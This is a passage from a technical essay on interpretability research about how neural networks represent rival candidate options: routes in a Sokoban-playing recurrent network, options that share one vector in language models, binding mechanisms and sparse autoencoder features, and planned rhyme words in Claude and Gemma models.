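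A route begins with short stubs. When the board comes in, one set of kernels activates a few squares next to each box and each target. Other kernels then extend these stubs by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Let r(x, y) be the strength of "box right" on a square and d(x, y) the strength of "box down", with x counting columns to the right and y counting rows downwards. In simplified form, the forward extension of "box right" is

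new r(x, y) = w · r(x − 1, y) + u · d(x, y − 1) + …

The first term covers a box pushed right from the square on the left, which lands on (x, y) and can continue right. The second covers a box pushed down from the square above, which also lands there and can then turn right. The weight w for going straight is larger than the weight u for turning, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them. In backward extension, a square gets a "right" arrow if a trail already starts on the square to its right. These weights describe how each push changes a box's position, although nobody gave the network a model of the game.

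Trails would extend through walls and past targets if the network didn't add negative values there that stop them. When a trail reaches a dead end, the kernels that built it also carry the negative value back along it, weakening it square by square.

In a 20 × 20 level built to show this, a trail growing backward from the target reached a junction where going straight was a stronger option than turning. The straight branch continued, turned a corner and hit a wall. Its arrows then weakened all the way back to the junction, and the other branch replaced it and led to the solution. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the trail went straight through the wall and the network did not find the correct route. They repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned square had suddenly lost strength next to a negative value. The edit prevented the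 loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that track distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that track the next ten or so moves.

As with the abandoned chess moves, it is unclear whether the network kept the second branch at that junction or computed it again after the first branch failed. The distinction may matter little in this network, because the extension kernels act at every tick and keep supplying both branches as long as the trail reaches the junction. Erasing the weak branch would probably remove it only until the next update.

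If several directions are active on one square, they compete. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and inhibits the channels for other directions on that square. Averaged over the trained network's kernels, the strength of these connections is about 0.5 for a channel's effect on itself and 0.2 for its inhibition of a rival. A stripped-down calculation with these numbers shows how a small lead grows:

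new d = 0.5d − 0.2r
new r = 0.5r − 0.2d

At each update, the difference d − r shrinks to 0.7 of its size and the sum d + r shrinks to 0.3 of its size, so the ratio of the difference to the sum grows by a factor of 7/3. If the two directions start at 0.52 and 0.48, the weaker one drops below zero after four updates. In the actual network, other inputs keep the stronger direction from fading.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights. They found long- and short-term path channels and extension kernels in all four, and the same pattern of competition between directions in most of them.

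### Two equally good routes

In a level designed to show the competition, a box could reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. At the second tick of the first step, the path channels showed both routes, and "down" and "right" were similarly strong on the box's square.

The kernels then extended the trails from both ends and around the corners. Four ticks after both routes had become visible, "down" won the tie on the box's square because its connection to itself is slightly stronger than that of "right". The winning direction spread along its route and the other route faded.

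The researchers then set the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels to zero and ran a similar level. Both routes stayed active, so in the normal network the second route disappears because the first suppresses it.

The fading route meets the three conditions for a candidate option. It consists of pushes the figure could make, the network represents it without taking it, and its strength counts in favour of those pushes. The evidence is more direct than in chess, where Cruz had to average over groups of puzzles, because both routes appear at the same tick of a single run. However, the researchers designed the level to produce a tie, so the result shows that the network can represent two routes at once but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

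Another experiment shows what the strengths measure. The researchers wrote two partial routes, 13 and 7 squares long, into the network's starting state, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the longer one and deleted the shorter, because the longer route's last stretch arrived with higher activation. When the researchers instead left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

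The network favours the route that connects first or most strongly, which is usually the shorter one because trails grow at a limited speed. It does not compare the lengths of finished routes, though a researcher who saw it prefer the shorter of two candidates might easily conclude that it had attached a length to each.

Other channels may also represent losing routes. In informal notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues say that one seems to contain alternative paths and that another responds to all possible paths that lead to targets. These descriptions come from looking at the channels, so they are suggestions for where to test.

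### One map, several pairs of routes

In the level with the tie, the two routes share only the box's square and the target. Each arrow in between can belong to only one of them. Routes that meet halfway are harder to separate. Take a box at S, a target at T and open floor all around, with these arrows in the path channels:

```
S →↓     a ↓      ·
b →      X →↓     c ↓
·        d →      T
```

From S, the box can go right to a or down to b, and both ways lead to X. From X, it can go right to c or down to d, and both lead to T. Suppose the network represents two complete routes. The map fits either of these pairs:

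| | One route | The other route |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that touch at X | S, a, X, c, T | S, b, X, d, T |
| Routes that cross at X | S, a, X, d, T | S, b, X, c, T |

In both cases, "down" is active at S, a, X and c, and "right" is active at S, b, X and d. The map shows the union of the routes, but not which first half goes with which second half. It would look the same if the network represented all four routes. If two routes meet at m squares between the box and the target, their arrows allow 2^(m+1) routes, so counting the possible paths through a map may greatly overstate the number of candidates.

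Bush and colleagues mostly use the boxes' routes to illustrate how plans form, partly because the paths of the figure that pushes the boxes often cross. When paths intersect, it is usually unclear why a given square is in the plan.

The DRC can handle one kind of overlap, in which two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions at different times. A short-term channel holds the earlier push, and a long-term channel holds the later one. The earlier push suppresses the short-term arrow for the later push until the first box has passed, and then the later push moves into its own short-term channel. This separates two stages of one plan by time, but rival routes for a single box have no such order because the box will take only one of them.

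The strengths of the arrows could also separate routes. If a and c had strong arrows and b and d had weak ones, with "right" stronger than "down" at X, the strong arrows would trace one route and the weak ones another. The routes would stay separate only if later updates kept the strengths matched. The extension kernels don't seem suited to that, because each responds to the arrows near a square regardless of which route they belong to. But the information might be in other channels, since the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96. They also cannot explain how the network switches between boxes partway through a plan, so their account of how it keeps track of its tasks is incomplete.

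### Whole plans or pieces of plans

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, presents the DRC as an example of a network that searches over plans. On a strict reading, the options it chooses between should therefore be plans.

Much of what happens inside the network involves units smaller than a whole route. Trails start at boxes and targets before they are connected, so a trail that leads back from a target may not yet belong to any box. The competition takes place on single squares, and no known channel holds a score for a whole route. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, a box's trail first led to a target that caused a conflict, and then joined a trail the network had already built to a different target. That looks more like assembling a plan from parts than replacing one complete plan with another.

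Still, connected pieces can act together. A wall at the far end of a route can weaken the first push, because the negative values travel back along the whole route. In the experiment with the 13-square route, two routes reached the target and only one remained. Perhaps pieces become a plan once they connect, but all the pieces in the grid above are connected, and it is still unclear whether they form a plan.

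The pairing makes no difference to the next push, because there are two candidates at S, "right" and "down", whichever way the routes continue. It matters only if we count whole sequences as candidates, and in that case it should affect how a problem later in a route changes the first push.

A researcher could test this by forcing a negative value onto the arrow at c, as a wall would, while both arrows at S are still active. If the network represents the touching routes, "right" should weaken at S, because the touching route through c starts by going right. If it represents the crossing routes, "down" should weaken instead. If it represents only pieces of routes, neither arrow should weaken much more than the other, because a box that reaches X from either side can still leave through d. Blocking d instead of c should weaken the opposite arrow if the network represents whole routes, and should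 again affect both arrows about equally if it represents only pieces.

The kernels' bias toward straight lines complicates this test. A negative value at c first weakens the "right" arrow at X. The weakening then spreads more strongly to b, which is in line with that arrow, than to a, which is around a corner. "Down" at S would then weaken most, as expected from crossing routes, even if the network held no information about pairs.

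To get around this, the researcher needs to test both pairings on the same board. As in the experiment with the 13-square route, they could write routes into the hidden state, one shortly after the other, before either direction wins. Some runs would get the touching pair and others the crossing pair, with the order balanced so that the same first push isn't always written in earlier. The arrows would be the same in all runs by the time the researcher blocks c. If blocking c still weakened a different first push depending on which pair was written in, the network must have stored which pieces belong together, either in the strengths of the arrows or in other channels. If the pair made no difference, the network would have two candidate first pushes and a shared set of pieces for continuing them, and there would be no good reason to say it represents one pair of routes rather than the other.

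## Telling candidates apart when they share one vector

Two crossing routes in the Sokoban network share some squares, but each also has squares of its own. A language model that represents several options at a single token position has only one vector for all of them. To identify candidates in that vector, a researcher has to decode each part while the others are present and check whether anything encodes which parts belong to the same candidate.

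### Two meanings of superposition

Feature superposition means storing more features in a vector than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the standard reference. Latent reasoning researchers also use "superposition" for a candidate mixture, where one vector encodes several candidate options at once. A candidate mixture concerns what is active in a single forward pass, while feature superposition concerns everything a network can represent across all its inputs.

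Candidate mixtures and feature superposition can each occur without the other. In the Sokoban network, "down" and "right" have separate channels, so when both are active on a box's square, the vector there is a candidate mixture even though the directions encoding the two moves don't overlap. A network could also have superposition without a mixture if it stored 5,000 possible moves along overlapping directions in 768 dimensions but only ever activated the one it was about to play. So evidence that a layer stores many features is not evidence that the network represents several options at a time.

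### How much the other features interfere

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, start from the weighted sum of feature directions described earlier, h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where each direction vᵢ has length 1 and most of the strengths aᵢ are zero on any given input. To read the strength of feature j, a researcher takes the dot product of its direction with h:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

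The sum on the right is interference from the other active features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product that averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. If k other features are active, all with strength a, their variances add up to a²k/d, so the typical error is

a · √(k/d)

GPT-2 small, an older language model, has 768 dimensions. With four other active features, the typical error is √(4/768), or about 7% of a feature's strength. With 50, it is about 26%. Fifty is closer to the usual number. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of this model, and these used an average of 35 to 44 features per token.

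If a researcher counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds half the normal strength, an absent feature almost never passes when four others are active. When 50 are active, about 2.5% of absent features pass, or about 250 false detections in a dictionary of 10,000. Ranking two candidates is harder because both readings contain errors. The typical error in their difference is √(2k/d), where k is the number of other active features and d is the dimension of the vector. If one candidate is stronger by 0.2, the weaker one has the higher reading about 2.5% of the time with four other features active and 29% of the time with 50.

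These figures assume random directions of equal strength. A trained network can do better by placing features that often occur together at wider angles, or by ignoring weak readings. But rival candidates tend to be alike, and similar features often have similar directions. If "capture with the knight" and "capture with the bishop" have a dot product of 0.4, a vector that contains only the knight capture, at strength 1, gives a reading of 0.4 for the bishop capture. The overlap c and the two readings r₁ and r₂ determine the real strength of the second candidate:

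a₂ = (r₂ − c·r₁) / (1 − c²)

Here that comes to zero. A researcher who leaves out this correction will find a runner-up in runs that had only one candidate.

All of this assumes that features combine by addition. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each pushed a language model towards a different task, but their sum pushed it towards a third, unrelated task. Another vector steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may be unlike anything the model produces in ordinary use. He rejects this objection because nobody has defined what makes a vector natural. Either way, adding the directions for two candidates by hand doesn't guarantee a state that later layers treat as containing both.

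### Every step found, but no plan defined

Perfect readings would not be enough to identify plans. Take four directions at right angles, "left" and "right" for the first step and "up" and "down" for the second. A network that represents the plans "left then up" and "right then down" by adding their steps has the vector

(left + up) + (right + down)

If the plans were "left then down" and "right then up", it would have

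(left + down) + (right + up)

These are the same vector, so even a probe that finds all four steps without error can't determine which two plans the network represents. The crossing Sokoban routes were ambiguous for the same reason. If two ten-step plans differ at every step, their sum fits 512 different pairs of plans.

Researchers call this the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes variable binding as the ability to combine representations of objects and relations while keeping each one intact. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector indicates that both animals are in the scene, but not which one is sitting on the other. More dimensions reduce interference but don't help with binding. A more powerful probe doesn't help either, because both arrangements produce the same vector, so any decoder gives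 the same answer for both.

The same problem arises with options and their values, because the sum of "left", "right", "good" and "bad" doesn't show which option is good. A network can avoid this by using the strength of each option as its value, as in 0.9·left + 0.2·right. This binds one number to each option without a separate binding mechanism, which may be enough for a network that only has to choose. It stops working when each option has two attributes, such as a reward and a risk, or a next step of its own. The researcher also has to show that the strength tracks how good the option is rather than, for instance, how likely it is to be available.

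Two prompts that differ only in which option has which value can test whether a vector records that pairing. For example, a model might choose between going left, going right and waiting, where waiting is always worth 10. In one prompt left is worth 9 and right is worth 2, and in the other those values are swapped. The model waits both times. If the vector just before its answer is a plain sum of options and values, it is the same for both prompts, and every decoder scores 50% at telling them apart. A reliably higher score means that the vector has some information about which value belongs to which option.

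That information might only be a stored fact about the prompt. To test this, the researcher could replace the pairing in one run with the pairing from the other and then suppress "wait". If the pairing helps the model rank its remaining options, the model should fall back on the option the inserted pairing favours.

### Ways to keep the pieces together

When each candidate has its own position, as is partly true in the chess network, the position indicates which information belongs together. A network needs another way to group that information when the candidates share one vector.

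One way to tell the plans apart is to give each whole combination of steps, such as "left then up", its own direction, called a conjunctive feature. The sums for the two pairs of plans then differ. However, the number of directions grows quickly with the length of the plan. With four possible moves per step, two-step plans need 16 conjunctive directions, compared with eight for the separate steps, and ten-step plans need 1,048,576, compared with 40. A network could use fewer directions by having features for consecutive pairs of steps, but if two plans share their middle step, those features don't show which beginning goes with which ending.

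A network can also keep each plan in a separate slot. Let x be the sum of the steps in one plan and y the sum of the steps in the other. The network multiplies each by a different matrix before adding them:

r = Ax + By

If the plans now exchange their second steps, r changes. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention does something similar, because each head multiplies what it reads by its own matrix and adds the result to the vector. The match is inexact because these matrices pass on only part of the information and nothing ensures that their outputs are well separated.

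Slots can mislead researchers because the step "left" now has two directions, A·left and B·left, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. If the matrices are random rotations in 768 dimensions, the dot product of these directions is typically only about 0.04, so a probe trained to find "left" in the first slot would hardly respond to it in the second. If the network kept its chosen plan in one slot and a rejected plan in the other, a probe that worked well on chosen plans could miss the rejected ones entirely. A sparse autoencoder might find both directions but list them as unrelated features.

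In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The result is a table of numbers called a tensor product. With left = (1, 0), right = (0, 1), up = (1, 0) and down = (0, 1), the two pairs of plans give different tables:

```
left⊗up + right⊗down       left⊗down + right⊗up
        1  0                       0  1
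        0  1                       1  0
```

Multiplying "left" by the first table gives back "up", and multiplying it by the second gives "down". These tables are large, since the tensor product of two vectors with 768 entries each has 589,824 entries. Later schemes compress the table to the length of the original vectors, but recover the partners only approximately. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the evidence for such schemes in real networks as mixed. One study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, found little sign of them, while a study of recurrent networks found related structures.

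### Binding vectors in language models

The best direct evidence of a binding code comes from text that mentions several people. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the open-weight language model LLaMA-30b passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand.

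Feng and Steinhardt hypothesized that the model adds a tag, called a binding ID vector, to each item. Alice and France get the first tag, and Bob and Thailand get the second. Names and countries use different vectors for the same tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then swapped the tags on the two countries without changing the countries themselves.

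| Tags exchanged | Original answer about the first person | Original answer about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping both sets restored the original pairing, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Moving the items' position signals past each other also changed little, so the model was not simply matching the first name with the first country.

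The tags are fairly general. On the question about capitals, with three pairs in the passage, tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model binds items differently, so the mechanism is not universal.

A model could use such tags to connect "route A" with "short" and "route B" with "long" when the prompt describes both routes. But the tags depend on each item having its own token position. If the model added tagged steps together in one vector, the result would be

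(left + t₁) + (up + t₁) + (right + t₂) + (down + t₂)

If a network only adds tags to items that share a vector, the result doesn't show which tag belongs to which item, because exchanging "up" and "down" gives the same total. To bind them, the network needs slots, conjunctive features or some form of multiplication. Evidence of binding IDs across a prompt therefore doesn't show that a network binds candidates mixed together at one token.

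Tags are also easy to overlook. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confuses two tags when their vectors are close and distinguishes them when the vectors are far apart. The vectors need no other meaning. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a sparse autoencoder or an ordinary probe may therefore find no useful signal in the tags. A researcher could find every option and every value in a prompt and wrongly conclude that nothing connects them.

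*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) extended this work to ten binding tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It found that models often retrieve an item by its order in the passage, but this signal becomes diffuse for items in the middle. The models combine this signal with a lexical mechanism, which uses the content of the bound partner, and a reflexive one, in which a pointer leads directly to the answer. An experiment with only two options has no middle items, so it could give too simple a picture of how a model keeps track of six.

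### Do learned features supply units to count?

A researcher who doesn't know how a network divides up its options might use a sparse autoencoder to find the divisions, treating each learned feature, or latent, as one unit. The autoencoder's training penalises using many latents at once, which affects which units it finds. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, including one for "blue square", because it can then represent a coloured shape with one active latent instead of two.

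The same would happen with plans. A small dictionary might describe our mixture with four active latents, one for each step, while a larger one might have latents for whole plans. The plan latents wouldn't prove that the network binds the steps, because the dictionary could learn them from runs in which only one plan was active, even if the network just adds steps together.

Take a latent that adds up the strengths of the two steps in its plan and becomes active above 1.5. These are the totals for one plan and for a mixture:

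| Steps in the vector | Left then up | Left then down | Right then up | Right then down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| left, up, right, down | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the single plan, only the right latent is active. On the mixture, all four are active, so a researcher would count four plans when the network had combined two. A more selective encoder could activate just two latents, but either pair would rebuild the vector equally well, so we could learn nothing about the network from which pair was active. A plan latent is evidence of binding only if it responds differently to mixtures that contain the same steps in different pairings.

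Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries converge on a complete list of indivisible features. Their dictionaries for GPT-2 small ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary. A network may therefore represent a candidate even if a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no latent for it.

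To test whether latents are indivisible, a second sparse autoencoder was trained on the directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It reconstructed each direction from an average of about four simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words that begin with E. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns are far from exact. They are still good evidence that one latent can combine several parts, and that dictionary size affects how many parts a researcher counts.

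Feature splitting and absorption also change the count. In splitting, one broad latent becomes several narrower ones when the dictionary grows. In absorption, a general latent turns off wherever a more specific one is active, and the specific latent takes over its contribution. If "left then up" absorbed "left", the "left" latent would be off in the runs where the network represented going left and then up, so a researcher who checked only that latent would miss the candidate.

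Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that the answer to their title's question depends on what one compares. Two latents can be similar in direction, in when they are active, or in how removing them changes the output. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. In their model of splitting, a latent divides into several that have the same direction but are active on different inputs. By direction, the parts are one feature. By activity, any two parts have a similarity of zero. Each part's similarity to the original latent is

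√(mᵢ/m)

where mᵢ/m is its share of the original's squared activity. If a "left" latent splits into four equal parts, each has a similarity of only 0.5 to the original.

For counting candidates, effects on the output seem the most relevant, because whether two representations are one candidate depends on what later layers do with them. But the measure of these effects also depends on timing. When the output responds linearly, it works out as

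similarity of effects = similarity of activity × cosine between the two output changes

Two latents that are never active together therefore score zero, even if both make the network go left. For example, one might be active only in the morning levels of a game and the other only in the evening levels. To find out whether two latents promote the same candidate, a researcher should compare only the output changes, the last factor in the formula. Checking whether two candidates were present in the same run requires the latents' activity in that run rather than an average over many inputs.

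### Cleaner neurons

The count would depend less on the researcher's tools if the network's neurons were good units. A neuron is one of the numbers inside an MLP, and the architecture fixes how many there are. But researchers turned to learned dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He adds that these shares depend on what counts as "one thing". In the image models he retrained, smaller networks saved space by having broader neurons, not by combining unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller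 network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested related claims on a larger Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some had several unrelated roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Neurons that are easy to interpret one at a time may therefore still be hard to interpret together.

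*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a language model's running total. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for two unrelated prompts, one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel and the other asking about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

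If these results hold up, the pieces of a candidate would be easier to identify. A researcher could look for a neuron that promotes "left" without first choosing a dictionary size, and could be more confident that its activity didn't come from an unrelated concept. There would also be less reason to expect one neuron to contribute two different options at once.

Even if each candidate has its own neuron, the shared vector can still hold a mixture. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total. Four clean neurons for "left", "up", "right" and "down" would therefore produce the same ambiguous sum described earlier. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects feature superposition in the running total but not in the neurons,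 partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

Even if each neuron had only one job, the neurons would not be a list of candidates. The John neuron has one job, but it would be active for two plans that begin with the same word. A broad "go left" neuron in a small network could also cover many routes. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a single candidate could be spread across many neurons in the same way. A neuron whose only job is to represent "e6 is undefended" would represent a feature of the state rather than a candidate.

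Connections between neurons or features may not establish the pairing either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect set of features would have to pass information through a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features, so large weights can connect features that never interact on real inputs. A strong connection from "left" to "up" might be a side effect of this compression.

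The prompts with swapped payoffs would be a better test of neurons. The researcher would record every neuron at the last position while the model waits, under both prompts, and look for any that respond to which payoff goes with which option, such as a neuron that is active only when left pays 9. Such a neuron could not get this pairing from a plain sum at that position, so attention must have brought it from the earlier tokens, where each option still had its own vector.

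## Candidate rhyme words held at one token in language models

The first line of a rhyming couplet sets the sound that the second must end on, but several words usually fit. A single token, the line break, separates the two lines. If a model represents several possible rhyme words before it writes the second line, it could hold them all at that token, as a candidate mixture in one vector. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found signs of this in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other groups have since studied rhyme in open-weight models. These later studies have found considerable evidence about rhyme but much less about individual words.

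### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Anthropic researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the origin of "rabbit" using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces the model's MLPs and breaks their computation into features. They found important features at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words with similar endings, including "rabbit" and "habit".

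When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, "habit" became a much more common ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, take this as evidence that the "rabbit" features helped cause the original line. The edit also removed the earlier word "like", which leads into "rabbit" but not "habit".

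The researchers also inserted words by taking a feature for "green" from another poem and activating it at the line break. Haiku then wrote lines that ended in "green" even where this broke the rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), a replication on smaller models, gives a 70% success rate for inserted words over 25 poems. In the carrot poem, the same edit at any other token had no effect. The researchers saw features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan the ending or the transcoder missed some of the words.

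The 70% success rate is evidence that a word inserted at the line break can shape the whole next line. But "green" wasn't a likely candidate in most of those poems, so a successful insertion doesn't show that Haiku had already represented the word.

### Was "habit" a standing rival?

The changed ending doesn't show whether Haiku represented "habit" alongside "rabbit" from the start or only after the edit, because later layers can compensate for a missing part.

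The "habit" features were already active in the normal run, which suggests that "habit" was a standing rival. A researcher could have used those features to predict the replacement. In another experiment on Haiku, the model had to name one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about. Its activations contained features for preeclampsia, the most likely diagnosis, and for disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. It normally asked about visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. After the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it asked about loss of appetite, which fits the other diagnosis. The two diagnoses are rival interpretations of the patient's condition rather than rival actions, but a researcher could again have predicted the replacement from the unedited run.

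Activity before the edit is not conclusive, though. The researchers traced back from the output "rabbit", which identifies what contributed to that word but doesn't measure whether "habit" worked against it. The two words also share most of their sounds, so a "habit" feature might be partly active just because "rabbit" is. And the edit left the rhyme sound in place, so Haiku could have used it to find "habit" afterward. It would have had to do so in the later layers at the line break or within the next few tokens, because the wording had already changed by the fourth word of the line.

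Suppressing both words while leaving the sound features alone would help settle this. If "habit" still appeared as often, Haiku was computing it afresh. The researchers suppressed both words in one experiment, but they inserted "green" at the same time, so the result doesn't show what Haiku would have written without that insertion. They could also strengthen "habit" slightly without changing "rabbit". If "habit" was already a candidate, Haiku should then write it some of the time, and the words leading up to it should change as well.

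Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied the couplet again in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They jointly trained one language model to turn an activation vector into a short text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. The text for the activation at the line break mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned the original and edited texts back into vectors and steered Opus with the difference. This worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

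This may not be a case of two candidates swapped for two others, because one phrase in the original text was "the habit of a rabbit", where the two words belong to a single ending and don't compete for last place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that these texts can contain invented details. And because they changed both words at once, we can't tell whether each change had its own effect. Changing only "habit" to "house" would be more informative. If the words are separate candidates, "rabbit" should stay about as common, and "house" should become about as common as "habit" was.

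### A condition that many words meet

Suppose the first line ends in "night", and a feature at the line break is active whenever the next line should rhyme with "night". This feature makes "light", "sight", "flight" and dozens of other words more likely. Should we count each of these words as a separate candidate?

We should not count a feature that represents a condition on the last word, such as its rhyme sound, as representing each word that meets the condition. Someone who has to name a prime number below 100 hasn't yet thought of all 25 of them. Similarly, the model can apply the condition when it gets to the end of the line, without having represented any of the words at the line break.

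A small calculation shows how far a condition alone can go. Say the model has written everything except the last word, and scores each possible word w by

score(w) = m(w) + s · R(w)

Here m(w) is how well the word fits the meaning of the line, R(w) is 1 if it rhymes with "night" and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the strength of the rhyme feature. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With four words to choose from, the results are:

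| Word | m(w) | No rhyme feature (s = 0) | Rhyme feature on (s = 4) | Rhyme feature on, "light" excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 2 | 24% | 64% | – |
| sight | 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| flight | 0 | 3% | 9% | 24% |
| dark | 3 | 64% | 3% | 9% |

The last column looks just like the result of the "rabbit" experiment. Excluding the favourite produces another plausible rhyme, "sight", although nothing at the line break represented that word. A rhyming replacement is therefore not evidence that the model had stored a runner-up. The evidence for Haiku is stronger only because researchers saw features for the replacement word before the edit.

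The calculation also suggests how to tell a condition from candidates. Strengthening the rhyme feature raises all the rhyming words together, so it can't change the odds between two of them:

log [P(light) / P(sight)] = m(light) − m(sight)

The strength s no longer appears in the equation. If the line break also held the words themselves, with strengths a(light) and a(sight), the right-hand side would gain the term a(light) − a(sight), and changing one strength would shift the odds. Researchers should keep the rest of the second line fixed when they measure this shift, because an edit that changes the earlier words also changes which ending fits their meaning.

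In a couplet, the rhyme feature is not itself a candidate, even though it concerns the model's own output and favours certain endings. The first line has already fixed the sound, so the remaining choice is between words that rhyme, and the feature does not distinguish between them. In a poem where the model was free to end on "-ight" or "-ake", features for the two sounds could be two candidates, described coarsely.

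### Two studies of Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues use two criteria to tell planning from improvising, which they apply to features active before the model writes a given token. First, passing the feature's direction through the output step must place a word that appears later in the output among the top-ranked tokens. Second, subtracting the feature must remove that word from the output and change both the next token and at least one token on the way to the word. A feature that affects the word only at the last moment counts as improvisation.

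They tried the carrot line on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, and other active features included some for the rhyme sound and some for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model seems to have found a good rhyme without planning a specific word.

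These criteria can identify a planned word but not a rival candidate, because they require the word to appear in the output. In Haiku's normal run, the "habit" features would fail the criteria however strong they were. The same limitation applies to code. Gemma wrote a program to arrange digits into the largest possible number, and the program began by sorting them. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "sort", the program began with "max" instead. This shows that the model had planned to sort, but not whether it had also represented "max" as another way to start. The same question remains open for "habit".

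Jacopin studied the same small Gemma model and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the model received a four-line poem up to "And found a hidden passage", missing only the rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and inserted one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005% except when the change was made at the last token of the prompt, where it reached 46%. The effect peaked at the last token in 95 of 136 such tests.

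The first version, from April 2026, presented this result as a replication of Haiku's planning site. A correction in July withdrew part of that claim, because the effective token is at the end of the prompt and further experiments found that the line break has no causal effect in these models. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to write the rhyme word anyway. The result shows that a feature can determine the next word, which agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma improvises. It is not evidence that the model represents rival candidate words, since Jacopin supplied the alternative.

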